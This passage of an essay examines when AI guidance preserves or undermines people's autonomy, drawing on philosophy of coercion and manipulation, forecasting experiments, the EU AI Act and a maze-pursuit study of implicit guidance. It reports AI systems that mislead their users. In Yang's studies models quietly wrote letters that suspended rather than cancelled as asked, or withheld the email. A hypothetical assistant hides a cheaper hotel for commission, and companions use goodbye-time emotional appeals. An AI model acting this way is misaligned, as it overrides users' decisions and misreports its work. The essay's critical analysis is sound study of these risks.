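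When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can reach. Suppose a driver in a semi-automatic car has two junctions ahead and can turn left or right at each, so she can reach four places. Her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the car takes over one junction, she can reach two places and has 1 bit. If it takes over both, she can reach only one place and has 0 bits, even if that is where she wants to go.

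Empowerment is also lower when controls work only some of the time. Suppose there is one junction, and the car obeys the driver half the time and otherwise picks one of the two directions at random. It goes the way she chose 75% of the time, but 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain after her choice. Her empowerment is therefore 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits, about a fifth of what a reliable control would give her.

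In 2020 Yuqing Du and colleagues proposed that assistive agents should aim to empower the people they help, by keeping many outcomes within their reach. Such agents don't need to know which outcome a person wants. Most assistive agents, such as Nakahashi and Yamada's supportive agent, try to infer a person's goal and then pursue it, so they can do harm if they infer the wrong one.

Evan Ellis, Vivek Myers and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2025. They trained a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. In a test with 18 people, most preferred it to a more conventional assistant. Their assistant made fewer suggestions, and people accepted a larger share of them.

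Empowerment measures how much power a person has, but not whether that power is worth having. A driver who can reach four towns she doesn't want to visit has 2 bits of empowerment, while a driver on the only road home has none. People also sometimes want to give up options, such as when they ask a car to drive them home so they can sleep.

The measure also misses some ways people can lose control. If an app leaves a road off the map, a simple count of outcomes still includes that road, because the driver could physically take it. A penalty for detours doesn't lower the count either, unless the designers treat the driver's pay as part of the outcome.

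### Controls that give the feeling without the power

If people accept directions because they have power over the system, they should accept them more readily when they have more power. Dietvorst and colleagues tested this with 816 people, who did the same forecasting task with different limits on editing. The table's figures for possible forecasts and bits assume that people forecast in whole percentiles.

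| Largest change allowed | Forecasts a person could reach for each student | Empowerment | Average change among people who used the model | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 bits | none | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 5 | 2.3 bits | 1.3 | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 11 | 3.5 bits | 2.6 | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 21 | 4.4 bits | 5.0 | 71% |

A little control over the outcome made people much more willing to accept the system, but additional control made almost no further difference. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control but not necessarily more of it. They did not test limits of 1 or 20 percentiles, so acceptance might change outside the range they tested.

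The result is a problem for the argument that people want to steer to protect themselves from mistakes. The model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average, so a change of 2 percentiles could remove at most about a ninth of a typical error. People who chose the model didn't use the full 2 percentiles. Either they greatly overestimated what the control could do, or they valued having a part in the forecast for some other reason.

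Gubaydullina and colleagues suggest that researchers try giving people only the illusion of control, which might win their acceptance without making the forecasts worse. This might well work, as disconnected buttons at pedestrian crossings do. But these forecasting experiments did not test fake controls. Even the 2-percentile limit left people a little real control, which the researchers described honestly. Philosophers would object more to a control that does nothing.

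Giving people a little control can also lead them to give it up. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiment with 818 people, 30% of those who had been able to edit the model's forecasts in the first round chose to use them unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who had not. People who had edited also thought better of the model relative to themselves. Part of the gap may exist because people who couldn't edit made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they never found out how inaccurate their own forecasts would be.

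People in that experiment were right to rely on the model, since those who forecast alone did much worse. Relying on a dispatch app that puts the company's interests first may be a mistake, and a courier who can move each delivery by two minutes might take longer to notice the problem.

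## Philosophers on when guidance is coercion or manipulation

A courier may be pleased that she can move each delivery by two minutes while a dispatch app decides the rest of her day, but that doesn't settle whether the app controls her. Philosophers have proposed several tests for control, based on her motives, the threats she faces, or power that nobody has used yet. The tests are easiest to compare on the same three cases.

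In one case, a driver types in her sister's address and a navigation app tells her where to turn. In another, a dispatch system assigns jobs to a courier and, when she refuses one, cuts her pay the next day from €100 to €80. In a third, the driver asks an AI assistant to find a hotel near her sister's house. It shows her three and leaves out a cheaper one because only the other three pay its developer a commission.

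### Motives a person endorses

Much of the modern debate about autonomy starts from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay on free will, which Watson reprinted in *Free Will* (1982). Frankfurt distinguishes wanting something from wanting to want it. He calls the desire that moves a person to act her *will*. She has a *second-order volition* when she wants a particular desire to be her will.

Frankfurt compares two drug addicts who always give in. One hates his addiction and fights it. The desire for the drug is his own, but he has sided against it, so he can fairly complain that he takes the drug against his will. The other never considers which of his desires he wants to win. Frankfurt calls him a *wanton* and groups him with animals and small children, who may be clever about getting what they want but don't care which desires they act on.

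The driver wants to arrive soon and is happy to act on that wish, so she has the will she wants even though the app picks every turn. If the courier accepts a job only because she fears for her pay, she may dislike being moved by fear, as the addict dislikes his craving. But if she decides that protecting €20 is sensible, her will contains no conflict. The same is true of a robber's victim who thinks it wise to hand over the money. A test that looks only at the courier's motives can therefore miss what the company is doing to her.

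Frankfurt also considers someone who has lost an option without knowing it. He concludes that this person's will may be as free as before, since the person can still form desires and make decisions in the same way. By that reasoning, the assistant reduces the driver's freedom of action when it hides the hotel, but not her freedom of will.

Watson objects that Frankfurt's theory does not address where second-order volitions come from. The citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions people from birth, might want exactly the desires they have. Watson also asks why a second-order desire, which is just another desire, should represent the person any better than a first-order one. Frankfurt had already argued that once someone commits herself decisively to a desire, no question remains about whether she wants to want it. This stops the regress to ever higher-order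 desires, but it does not answer the objection about conditioning, because a brainwashed person can also be decisive.

Gerald Dworkin's *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) comes closer to the problem of the hidden hotel. Dworkin defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them. He describes a man in a cell who believes that every door is locked when one is not. The man has the liberty to leave but cannot use it because someone has misled him. The driver is in much the same position, since she could book the cheaper hotel if she knew about it.

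John Christman proposed in 1991 that whether a desire is autonomous depends on its history. Roughly, a desire passes his test if the person did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had she paid attention, and if nothing was impairing her reflection at the time. The driver would be unlikely to object if she learned how the navigation app calculated her route, but she probably would object if she learned why she came to want one of those three hotels. The courier already knows where her motive came from, so whether it passes depends on whether she rejects it.

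The test relies on what people would think if they looked back clearly, which is hard to establish. Someone whose upbringing made her deferential may approve of that upbringing. Christman can reply that the upbringing impaired her reflection, but then he needs a standard for unimpaired reflection that doesn't assume she ought to disapprove.

Other philosophers think that autonomy depends on a person's relationships as well as her motives. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar gathered several such accounts in *Relational Autonomy* (2000). On the milder accounts, people need others to develop the skills of deciding for themselves. Marina Oshana goes further and counts a person's actual power over her own life as part of autonomy. On her view, a courier who likes her work and agrees with every instruction still lacks autonomy if she has no other income and the company can drop her at any time.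 This explains why being content isn't enough for autonomy, but it also denies autonomy to nuns and soldiers, who may value obedience for good reasons.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, take a milder relational view. They accept that other people influence every decision, and require only that a person could, if asked, give a rough account of her reasons and endorse it. The driver can do this for a left turn even if she didn't think about it at the time. She could also give reasons for her hotel, such as its price and location, but she would leave out why she was choosing among those three.

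### Threats and what they make worse

Theories of coercion shift attention from the courier's motives to what the company does to her options. Robert Nozick, an American political philosopher, set the terms of this debate in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks his analysis into six conditions. For the courier they become:

1. The company aims to keep her from refusing a job.
2. It communicates a claim to her.
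3. According to that claim, the company will respond to a refusal in a way that makes refusing less attractive.
4. She finds the claim credible.
5. She does not refuse.
6. She holds back partly to make that response less likely.

Under the fifth condition, a courier who refuses and loses €20 was not coerced, although the company tried to coerce her. Some philosophers instead count the threat itself as coercion, since whether she gives in may depend only on her mood that morning. More strangely, the second condition implies that if the company cut pay after refusals but never told anyone, it would not be coercing its couriers in Nozick's sense, even if they guessed the rule and obeyed it.

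An offer can have the same structure as a threat. A robber can say "Your money or your life," and a drug company could make the same proposal to a patient who needs its medicine. To tell offers from threats, Nozick compares the outcome the person likes less with a *baseline*, the normal or expected course of events. If that outcome is worse for her than the baseline, the proposal is a threat.

The word "expected" can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner beats a slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how people ought to treat each other. Nozick suggests using whichever baseline the recipient prefers, so the proposal counts as a threat.

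*Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* discusses a case of Nozick's in which a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 now demands an unpleasant task as well. Morally, the dealer should not sell drugs at all, so by that standard the addict loses nothing. Nozick still calls the proposal a threat because the addict would prefer the usual sale.

Neither baseline is easy to apply. Frankfurt pointed out that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than usual, but is only making them a worse offer. And if preferences decide the matter whenever the baselines differ, it is unclear why they shouldn't always decide it. Michael Gorr accepted that they should, but the Stanford entry objects that customers who would like free electricity could then call the supplier's bill coercive.

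For the dispatch system, the choice of baseline decides almost everything. The company can describe one pay scheme in two ways:

| Description | Accepts every job | Refuses a job |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pay of €100, with a €20 deduction after a refusal | €100 | €80 |
| Standard pay of €80, with a €20 bonus for refusing nothing | €100 | €80 |

The courier has the same options whether the company presents the €20 as a bonus or a deduction. If the baseline is what usually happens, these terms are a threat to couriers who are used to €100 and an offer to couriers who are used to €80. A company could therefore lower everyone's pay to €80, wait a year, and introduce the "bonus". By this standard, offering the bonus would coerce nobody, although the company would have as much power over its couriers as one that announced a deduction.

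Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) blocks this manoeuvre with a moral baseline. On his account, a proposal is coercive if it would leave the person worse off than she ought to be, usually by violating her rights, and if she has no reasonable choice but to give in. What the courier is owed therefore matters more than what she is used to. If the company promised her €100 a day, or the freedom to refuse jobs, the deduction breaks that promise whatever the company calls it. Susser and colleagues note that Uber has insisted that its drivers are independent contractors. A company that says this will find it harder to explain why a contractor should lose money for turning down work.

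Whether she has a reasonable choice depends on her circumstances. Losing €20 may be trivial to a student who delivers at weekends and serious to someone behind on her rent, so the same rule could coerce one of them and not the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer thought that several baselines are useful and that the choice between them depends on what is at issue.

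Critics object that Wertheimer has to decide who is in the right before he can say whether anyone was coerced. As Kiener describes the dispute, they point to a police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot". The threat is legitimate but still seems coercive. Several of them define coercion without moral terms. David Zimmerman argues that even an offer can coerce if the person making it is actively keeping the other from something better, as a platform would if it offered poor pay and stopped couriers from working for its rivals. For Joel Feinberg, it is enough that someone arranges another person's options so that she must comply or suffer an unacceptable consequence, whoever caused her difficulties.

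Some of the disagreement may arise because people use the concept of coercion for different purposes. Kiener describes a view on which a threat can be serious enough to wrong someone without being serious enough to excuse what she does next. If the courier runs a red light to avoid a refusal on her record, the €20 penalty may wrong her but still be a poor excuse for endangering a pedestrian.

The hotel case isn't coercion under any of these theories, because the assistant makes no proposal. The navigation app makes no threat either, no matter how often it displays "must". It could come closest to coercion by making the driver feel bad. Kiener mentions an experiment in El Paso in which researchers put mirrors in shopping carts to make shoppers more conscious of their weight. The philosopher Brian Caloia argued that the shame this caused could be a real burden, and potentially a coercive one.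 An app that scolded the driver after every missed turn would impose a similar burden for disobeying, though it would be small and she could mute the app.

### Directives that serve the person's own reasons

Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) argues that one person can have legitimate authority over another. According to Raz's *normal justification thesis*, authority is normally legitimate when the person subject to it is likely to act better on the reasons she already has by following its directives than by trying to work out for herself what those reasons require.

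Suppose the driver faces many junctions with two possible roads. The app picks the faster road 90% of the time and she picks it 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right:

app right, driver wrong: 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27

driver right, app wrong: 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07

The driver and the app disagree at 34 of 100 junctions, and the app is right at 27 of those. If she followed the app only when she agreed with it, she would still be choosing every road herself and would be right 70% of the time. To do better, she has to let the app's instruction replace her own estimate. Raz holds that authoritative directives work this way, and that they should not be added to a person's other considerations.

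Under this argument, the driver can still overrule the app when she sees a fallen tree across the road, because she knows something the app doesn't and the figure of 90% no longer applies. Raz also thinks that on some matters it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide well, which may be why people don't want an agent to choose presents for their families. And a navigation app is closer to an expert than to a ruler, since the driver breaks no duty when she ignores it. Still, the argument shows how someone can follow forty instructions without giving up anything she has reason to keep.

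Raz's test supports following some of the dispatch system's instructions but not others. The courier's own reasons include her commitments, so once she has taken the job she has some reason to deliver parcels in an order that suits everyone. A system that can see where all the couriers are may arrange this much better than she could, and then it has a claim to be followed. An instruction that adds two more deliveries by leaving her no time to cycle safely has no such claim. The pay cut doesn't change this. It gives her a new reason to comply, but the test is whether the instruction served the reasons she had apart from the pay cut.

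The hotel case is more awkward. Even with commissions distorting its list, the assistant might find a better hotel than the driver would by searching alone. If so, she does better by relying on it, and the assistant passes the normal justification test. It would still violate Raz's separate principle that directives should rest on reasons that apply to the person who receives them, since the developer's commission does not apply to her. But the example shows the weakness of comparing guidance only with deciding alone, because an honest assistant would have served her better still.

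### Power that nobody has used

A courier who has never wanted to refuse a job has never lost pay for refusing, or adjusted her behaviour to avoid losing it. By Nozick's conditions the company is not coercing her, because the threat of losing pay plays no part in her reasons. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) suggests that she is nevertheless unfree. Pettit defines freedom as *non-domination*, meaning that nobody has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in one's choices. The standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave can do as he likes, but only while the master remains kind.

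On this account, the company dominates the courier if it can cut her pay or close her account without having to answer to anyone. It matters little how gently its dispatch system gives instructions. Advance notice, an appeal to someone independent, a union or a court could reduce the domination. A "refuse" button would help only if the company couldn't remove it whenever it liked. Pettit's demand is stronger than the demand for steering, because a person can have plenty of control over a system and still need someone else's permission to keep it.

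The navigation app's makers have little power over the driver while she can delete the app and install another. The assistant's developer has more, since Pettit counts manipulation and the rigging of options as interference. Even if the list of hotels is not rigged today, the developer could rig it tomorrow without her knowing. This view seems right to anyone who worries about a single assistant that people consult for everything, but it also seems to apply to all software that updates itself.

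Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the rival view that freedom is the absence of constraints, raise a version of this worry. They argue that the probability of interference by others reduces a person's freedom, and that a mere possibility is not enough, since a group of strong neighbours could always gang up on her. Pettit can answer that domination comes in degrees and that laws against assault keep the neighbours in check. Few such checks apply to the order in which an assistant lists hotels, so here the two sides may largely agree on whether the user's freedom is reduced and disagree mainly about why.

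### Influence that stays hidden

Susser and colleagues call what the developer does in the hotel case manipulation, and argue that it differs from persuasion and coercion. People who are persuaded or coerced know what is happening. A manager can persuade her staff to work late with arguments or overtime pay, or coerce them by threatening their jobs, and they understand how she is influencing them. A manipulator interferes with how people decide without their understanding it. Susser and colleagues remark that people who have been coerced feel used, whereas those who discover they were manipulated feel played.

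Their definition doesn't depend on whether the result is bad. In one of their examples, you plan to spend the evening drinking, although you agree that you shouldn't. Friends who have heard about your plan and know that you worry about your weight share articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them. You read the articles and decide not to drink, which you agree is the better choice. By this definition, the friends have still manipulated you, because you thought the decision was your own when they had planned it. If they had openly waved martinis in front of you to tempt you, they would not have manipulated you, even if you gave in and regretted it.

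Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who helped popularize nudging, doubts that anyone can define "hidden". He asks whether a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology of fear. Susser and colleagues reply that an influence is hidden when it violates assumptions people can usually rely on. Smokers can guess roughly why the pictures are there. If it turned out that the alcohol industry had paid for them to turn smokers into drinkers, the influence would have been hidden all along. The driver likewise assumes that the assistant chose the hotels because they suited her.

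Susser and colleagues apply this to Uber. They judge it clearly manipulative to show drivers "heat maps" that mix current demand with predictions, because drivers can't tell what they are looking at. They don't consider it manipulative to queue up the next ride before the current one ends, or to tell drivers they are $10 short of some arbitrary target, because drivers understand what is going on even though they are under pressure. The messages would become manipulative, in their view, if the company secretly timed them to arrive when a driver's bills were due.

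That possibility worried the legal scholar Karen Yeung in "Hypernudge" (2017). An ordinary nudge, such as putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria, is the same for everyone and doesn't change. Yeung argues that software can use data about one person, and about millions of similar people, to keep rearranging what that person sees as she responds to it. Susser and colleagues say such targeting makes manipulation more effective and more worrying, but they don't include it in their definition of manipulation. Their clearest example is a leaked Facebook document, reported by an Australian newspaper in 2017, about detecting when teenagers felt "useless" or "a failure". Facebook denied that it used this to target advertisements.

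They also think that manipulation has to be intentional, which makes their view hard to apply to AI. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) had six language models help a company founder think through a plan to sell shares to the public. The founder decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. In 36 of 90 runs the model wrote an email that only postponed the sale, in 45 it withheld the email, and in 9 it wrote what the founder had asked for. Presumably no developer intended this. If manipulation requires a human manipulator, the emails postponing the sale were not manipulative, although they would have misled a trusting founder just as deliberately misleading ones would.

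#### Manipulation in plain sight

Several philosophers deny that manipulation has to be hidden. Anne Barnhill points to blatant guilt trips, and Robert Noggle to Satan tempting Christ in the wilderness. Moti Gorin describes an employee who openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to drink so that he can beat the colleague to a promotion. On Noggle's theory, a manipulator tries to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what they ideally should be, and he can do that openly.

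Susser and colleagues answer that if the colleague can't resist the guilt trip, the employee has coerced him, and if he can resist but doesn't, he has acted on a bad reason. This stretches coercion to cover cases without any threat, which Nozick and Wertheimer would not accept. It also leaves nothing distinctive to say about a person who sees the guilt trip coming, resents it, and gives in. This matters for AI systems that talk. Yang cites research by Julian De Freitas and colleagues in which emotional appeals from AI companions, made just as people were saying goodbye, kept them in the conversation longer. "Manipulation" seems a natural word for such an appeal, but the appeal need not be secret, so Susser and colleagues would have to withhold the word.

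#### What European law prohibits

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act has banned selling, supplying or using an AI system that deploys subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, if three conditions are met. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm to them or to others, or be reasonably likely to.

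The Act's preamble (recital 29) includes techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist, as Barnhill and Noggle do. In other ways the ban is much narrower than the philosophers' definitions. For Susser and colleagues, the assistant manipulates the driver even if she would have booked the same hotel from a full list. Under the Act that would be a complete defence, and a slightly more expensive room is probably not significant harm in any case. A dispatch system that states its penalties openly would also fall outside this ban, because it deceives nobody. A separate ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, so it might apply to a company that timed its messages to a driver's unpaid bills.

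### Where the verdicts differ

| Test | Navigation app | Dispatch system | Assistant that hides a hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: has she the will she wants? | Yes | Only if she accepts being moved by the penalty | Yes |
| Christman: would she reject how her motive arose? | No | Perhaps | Probably |
| Wertheimer: does a threat leave her below what she is owed, with no reasonable choice? | No | Yes, if she has a right to refuse and needs the money | No |
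| Raz: does following it serve her own reasons better than deciding alone? | Yes | For some instructions | Possibly |
| Pettit: can someone interfere unchecked? | Hardly | Yes, even if she never refuses | Yes, even when the list is honest |
| Susser and colleagues: is the influence hidden? | No | No, if it states the penalty | Yes |

The tests disagree most about the assistant. It passes both Frankfurt's test, which is for inner conflict, and Wertheimer's, which is for threats. The theories are more useful as a list of different things that can go wrong than as competing definitions of control. A company that removed its penalties but began to hide options would do better on one test and worse on another.

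All of them more or less clear the navigation app, even though commands like "you must turn left" are what people in reactance experiments resent. The feeling and the fact can therefore come apart in both directions:

| | The system controls her | The system does not control her |
|---|---|---|
| **She feels controlled** | A courier takes a job she has a right to refuse, because she can't afford the pay cut | A driver bristles at "you must turn left" from an app she can switch off |
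| **She does not feel controlled** | A driver books a hotel without knowing that the assistant hid a cheaper one | A driver gladly follows directions to an address she typed in |

Yang's experiment with 360 Americans shows how easily people end up in the lower left cell. Participants imagined having $10,000 in a start-up and used an AI assistant to write a letter recommending the start-up to other investors. They then learned that the main backer had pulled out. All of them chose to withdraw and asked the assistant for a letter cancelling their investment. For one group of 60, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment and did not point out the change. Forty-five of them (75%) sent it. Yet they rated the assistant as no more inclined to question their decision than did people whose assistant had obeyed (2.57 against 2.52 on a seven-point scale), and no more inclined to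 change their minds.

The result is slightly weaker than it looks. People could have read the whole letter on the screen, and 34 of the 45 said afterwards that they wanted to suspend the investment. Of the people who had received the right letter, 43% said the same, which suggests that many participants were wavering anyway. But the other 11 sent a letter that suspended the investment and then said they still intended to cancel. The money was imaginary, which may have made people careless, though in real life people also skim the letters that assistants write for them.

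In other groups, the assistant questioned the decision before writing anything, or asked whether the person wanted its opinion. People noticed, and the groups' average ratings for how much it questioned them ran from 4.02 to 5.00. An assistant that argued was more annoying, and between 47% and 61% of these people sent a letter, compared with 88% of those whose assistant simply obeyed. But every letter they sent cancelled the investment, as they had asked.

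An open order that a person can refuse may wrong her less than an influence she never notices, mainly because she can weigh the order, ignore it, argue with it or complain to someone. According to Susser and colleagues, once she knows that someone is trying to influence her, that becomes one of the reasons she considers. A hidden influence deprives her of the chance to object and leaves her answerable for a choice that someone else shaped. The comparison holds only if she can refuse without losing much. A courier who would lose her rent money by refusing an order would surely prefer an assistant that quietly steered her towards a slightly worse hotel.

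It would be a mistake to conclude that the feeling of being controlled is worthless as evidence. How much a complaint tells us depends on a ratio:

strength of a complaint = P(feels controlled | is controlled) ÷ P(feels controlled | is not controlled)

Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of couriers who work under unfair penalties feel controlled, and 20% of other couriers do. The ratio is 4, so a courier's complaint multiplies the odds that she works under unfair penalties by four, and her silence divides them by four (0.20 ÷ 0.80). Open penalties probably produce a ratio well above 1, because people almost always know when someone is threatening them. Brusque wording lowers the ratio by annoying couriers whom nobody controls, and so does resignation among couriers who have stopped expecting anything better.

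The ratio is close to 1 when influence is hidden. The ratings in Yang's experiment hardly differed between people who got the letter they asked for and people who didn't, so an investigator could have learned little from whether someone complained. Feelings become informative again once the person learns what happened. If the driver finds out about the commission and doesn't mind, the omission may not have mattered to her. If she feels cheated, she has a specific grievance, which would count against the assistant under Christman's test. But someone has to tell her first, and the developer, who knows about the missing hotel, has little reason to do so.

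## Does guiding people without telling them preserve their autonomy?

An agent that guides people through its own movements gives no commands and makes no threats, so it avoids most of what people dislike about a dispatch app. But it chooses some of those movements to influence what people believe, and they may never realize this. Nakahashi and Yamada argue that this implicit guidance protects autonomy because people work out the better plan for themselves. A critic could answer that it protects only perceived autonomy, much as a hotel assistant does when it hides the cheapest room.

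### The pursuit game

Nakahashi and Yamada tested implicit guidance with a game in which a person and an agent move through an on-screen maze and try to trap one of two fleeing targets. The targets move as often as the person does, so she can't catch one alone. She and the agent have to close in from both sides, and neither can turn back, so they need to settle on the same target early.

The person can't easily see which target is better. In some mazes, the targets are in winding passages of similar length. In others, one passage is shorter but has a side exit, and the target may escape through it before the agent can get there. The agent can calculate which target is better because its program includes the rule by which the targets move, while the person knows only that the targets try to get away.

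The agent starts where three paths meet. The central path is the shortest way to either target, so taking it doesn't reveal which one the agent is heading for. Nakahashi and Yamada added the other two paths, which are detours, so that the agent's movements could reveal its target.

### Three assumptions about the person's goal

All three agents use the same planning method, which suits problems with a hidden fact, in this case which target the person is after. An agent scores 100 if it and the person trap that target, loses 100 if they trap the other one, and loses 1 for every step. As in the example of the two vans, the agents model her goal differently. One treats it as fixed, one as the best target, and one as something she updates by Bayes' rule as she watches the agent move.

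For the supportive agent, a detour can't change her mind, so it would only waste steps. This agent starts with even odds on the two targets and revises them as she moves. The explicit agent has an extra display that shows her the best target. The implicit agent's plan depends on what she concludes from each of its moves, and so on how likely she thinks the move would be if the agent were heading for a given target:

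P(move | target) = exp(β × value of the move for that target) ÷ the same quantity summed over all possible moves

The value of a move is the agent's expected score after making it. The number β sets how strongly the person watching expects the agent to choose good moves. If β is 0, she expects it to move at random and learns nothing from watching it.

The agents use a similar formula to predict the person's own moves, but the paper's first equation wrongly divides by a sum over targets. It should divide by a sum over her possible moves, so that the probabilities of those moves, given her goal, add up to 1. Suppose the upper target is worth 3 points more than the lower one whatever she does next, so that her next move gives no evidence of her goal. An agent that used the printed formula, with Nakahashi and Yamada's β of 1 for the person's moves, would still raise the odds on the upper target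 about twentyfold (e³ ≈ 20). The error is probably only in print, since the formula for the agent's moves has the correct sum, but anyone who rebuilds these agents should correct it.

### How a detour changes a belief

An invented example shows how the implicit agent works. Suppose the central path adds no steps for either target. The upper detour adds 2 steps on the way to the upper target and 12 on the way to the lower one, and the lower detour does the reverse. The person starts out giving the two targets even odds, and β is 0.5.

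| Agent's path | Chance of this path if the agent is heading for the upper target | Chance if it is heading for the lower target | Person's belief in the upper target afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 0.730 | 0.730 | 0.500 |
| Upper detour | 0.268 | 0.002 | 0.993 |
| Lower detour | 0.002 | 0.268 | 0.007 |

The chance of taking the upper detour to the upper target is exp(−0.5 × 2) = 0.368 divided by the sum for all three paths (1 + 0.368 + 0.002 = 1.370), or about 0.27. The detour makes sense for the upper target but almost no sense for the other, so it shifts her odds to about 148 to 1 in favor of the upper target.

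Suppose the upper target is the better one. Trapping it is worth 100 steps, failing is worth nothing, and the person's chance of going for it equals her belief that the agent is heading there. The central path is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50, and the upper detour is worth 0.993 × 100 − 2 = 97.3. The implicit agent therefore takes the detour, while the supportive agent would take the central path because it counts the detour only as two wasted steps.

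Nakahashi and Yamada set β for the agent's moves at 5, which in this example would make her almost certain after a single detour. But with four targets, two on each side, the upper detour would leave her at about 50:50 between the upper two, whereas a display could identify any of the four.

### What people did and how they felt

Nakahashi and Yamada recruited 100 adults in Japan through a crowdsourcing site and excluded 3 who failed some simple check mazes. The others each played 15 mazes, five with each agent, in random order. After each set of five, they rated the agent on four questions, each with a seven-point scale.

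People trapped the best target more often with either kind of guidance than with the supportive agent. Implicit and explicit guidance did not differ significantly, but this doesn't show that they worked equally well. Nobody told participants that the agent might guide them by its movements, so they evidently learned this as they played.

The test of captures treats each person's results from five mazes with each agent as independent, just as Cox and colleagues' tests of their chatbots treated repeated results from one person. Correcting for this should, at worst, lower the F statistic from 79.9 to about 16, still far above the 3.0 needed for significance, so the guidance almost certainly helped.

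The evidence about autonomy comes from one question: "Did you feel that you had the initiative when working with this agent?" People rated the implicit agent higher than the explicit one. But having the initiative is closer to leading than to acting willingly. A person who gladly followed the display could truthfully answer that she didn't have the initiative and still have acted autonomously.

Another problem is that only the explicit agent had an extra display. People also found that agent harder to work with, and Nakahashi and Yamada suggest that the extra information on the screen was a burden. If so, that burden could have lowered the ratings of initiative too.

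The agents also differed in how far they could adapt to the person. The explicit agent starts out certain that she is after the best target. It updates by multiplying its earlier belief in each target by the evidence from her moves, so its belief in the other target starts at zero and stays there. According to the published equations, it therefore never adjusts if she heads the other way. The implicit agent starts at 50:50, so it can still go along with her if she shows her preference early enough. People may have felt more initiative with the implicit agent because it was more responsive. That would support the view that people need to be able to steer the system, but it would be little evidence on whether showing is better than telling.

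In Gombolay and colleagues' experiment with Lego models, people preferred to have a robot allocate every task. Nakahashi and Yamada, however, describe the experiment as finding that people were most satisfied when they shared decisions with the robot, and they think their own ratings agree with that finding.

People found it no easier to identify the agent's target with either guiding agent than with the supportive one. Nakahashi and Yamada suggest that people did not see the guidance as a sign of what the agent intended. If so, the implicit agent changed people's plans without their recognizing what it was doing. But the explicit agent scored no higher even though its display named the target, so many people may have misunderstood the question.

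### Movement that people can read

Critics of covert guidance would say that the agent steered people without telling them. Defenders can reply that the agent did everything in full view. Its detour was also honest, in that it really was heading for the target it seemed to be heading for.

According to *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026), Dragan and colleagues were the first to distinguish legible from predictable robot motion. Motion is predictable if it is what an observer who knows the goal would expect. *Through the Clutter* (2024) describes motion as legible if a human partner can quickly and confidently infer the target from it. When a robot arm reaches for one of two side-by-side cups, a straight reach is predictable but ambiguous. A reach that swings wide at the start is less efficient but more legible.

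*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the usual measure, which is a weighted average of the observer's belief in the true goal as the movement unfolds:

legibility = sum of (weight at time t × belief in the true goal at time t) ÷ sum of the weights

Earlier moments usually get larger weights, because a clue is more useful when there is still time to act on it. Suppose the trip to the upper target has four stages with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1. On the central path, the person gives the upper target a probability of 0.5 until the last stage, when the target becomes obvious and the probability rises to 1, so the legibility is (2 + 1.5 + 1 + 1) ÷ 10 = 0.55. With the upper detour, she gives it a probability of 0.993 from the first stage, and the legibility is 0.99.

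*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites studies in which legible motion conveyed a robot's intent better and improved people's trust and comfort. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) warns, however, that legible motion can be harder to predict when it is exaggerated, and recommends that a robot yield or ask for clarification when its movement can't resolve an ambiguity. This advice also makes sense for implicit guidance, since a person who misreads a detour gets no other help.

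Legible motion, however, was designed to inform people about the robot's goal. Nakahashi and Yamada point out that earlier work of this kind assumes the person's own goal won't change, whereas their agent moves legibly in order to change it. The person can see the movement without seeing that purpose. In their model she treats the detour as ordinary travel by an agent that is heading up and doesn't always take the shortest path, so she can't conclude that the agent took the detour *because* she was watching. The agent may still be open with her in practice, because real people are better than the modeled person at recognizing why someone moved. A pedestrian who steps markedly to one side to let someone pass expects the other person to understand the gesture, and the other person usually does.

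Other movements are visible but still hard to understand. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) gives the example of an autonomous car that merges into an aggressive driver's lane to make him slow down. He sees the car, but he probably thinks it was just changing lanes. The paper describes this kind of influence as "manipulating the human's behavior". In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), robots choose actions that lead people, including the robots' opponents, into situations where their behaviour reveals their goals.

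Hansen and Jespersen (2013) proposed a test of transparency for policies that steer people's behaviour. *notes on the limits of nudge ethics manipulation* gives a later version, in which an influence is transparent if the people it affects can work out who is behind it, what it is for and how it works. The merging car fails this test because the driver can't tell what the merge is for. The agent in the maze probably passes if the person recognizes the detour as a signal and fails if they don't. Nakahashi and Yamada did not ask people whether they recognized it.

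### Nudges that people know about

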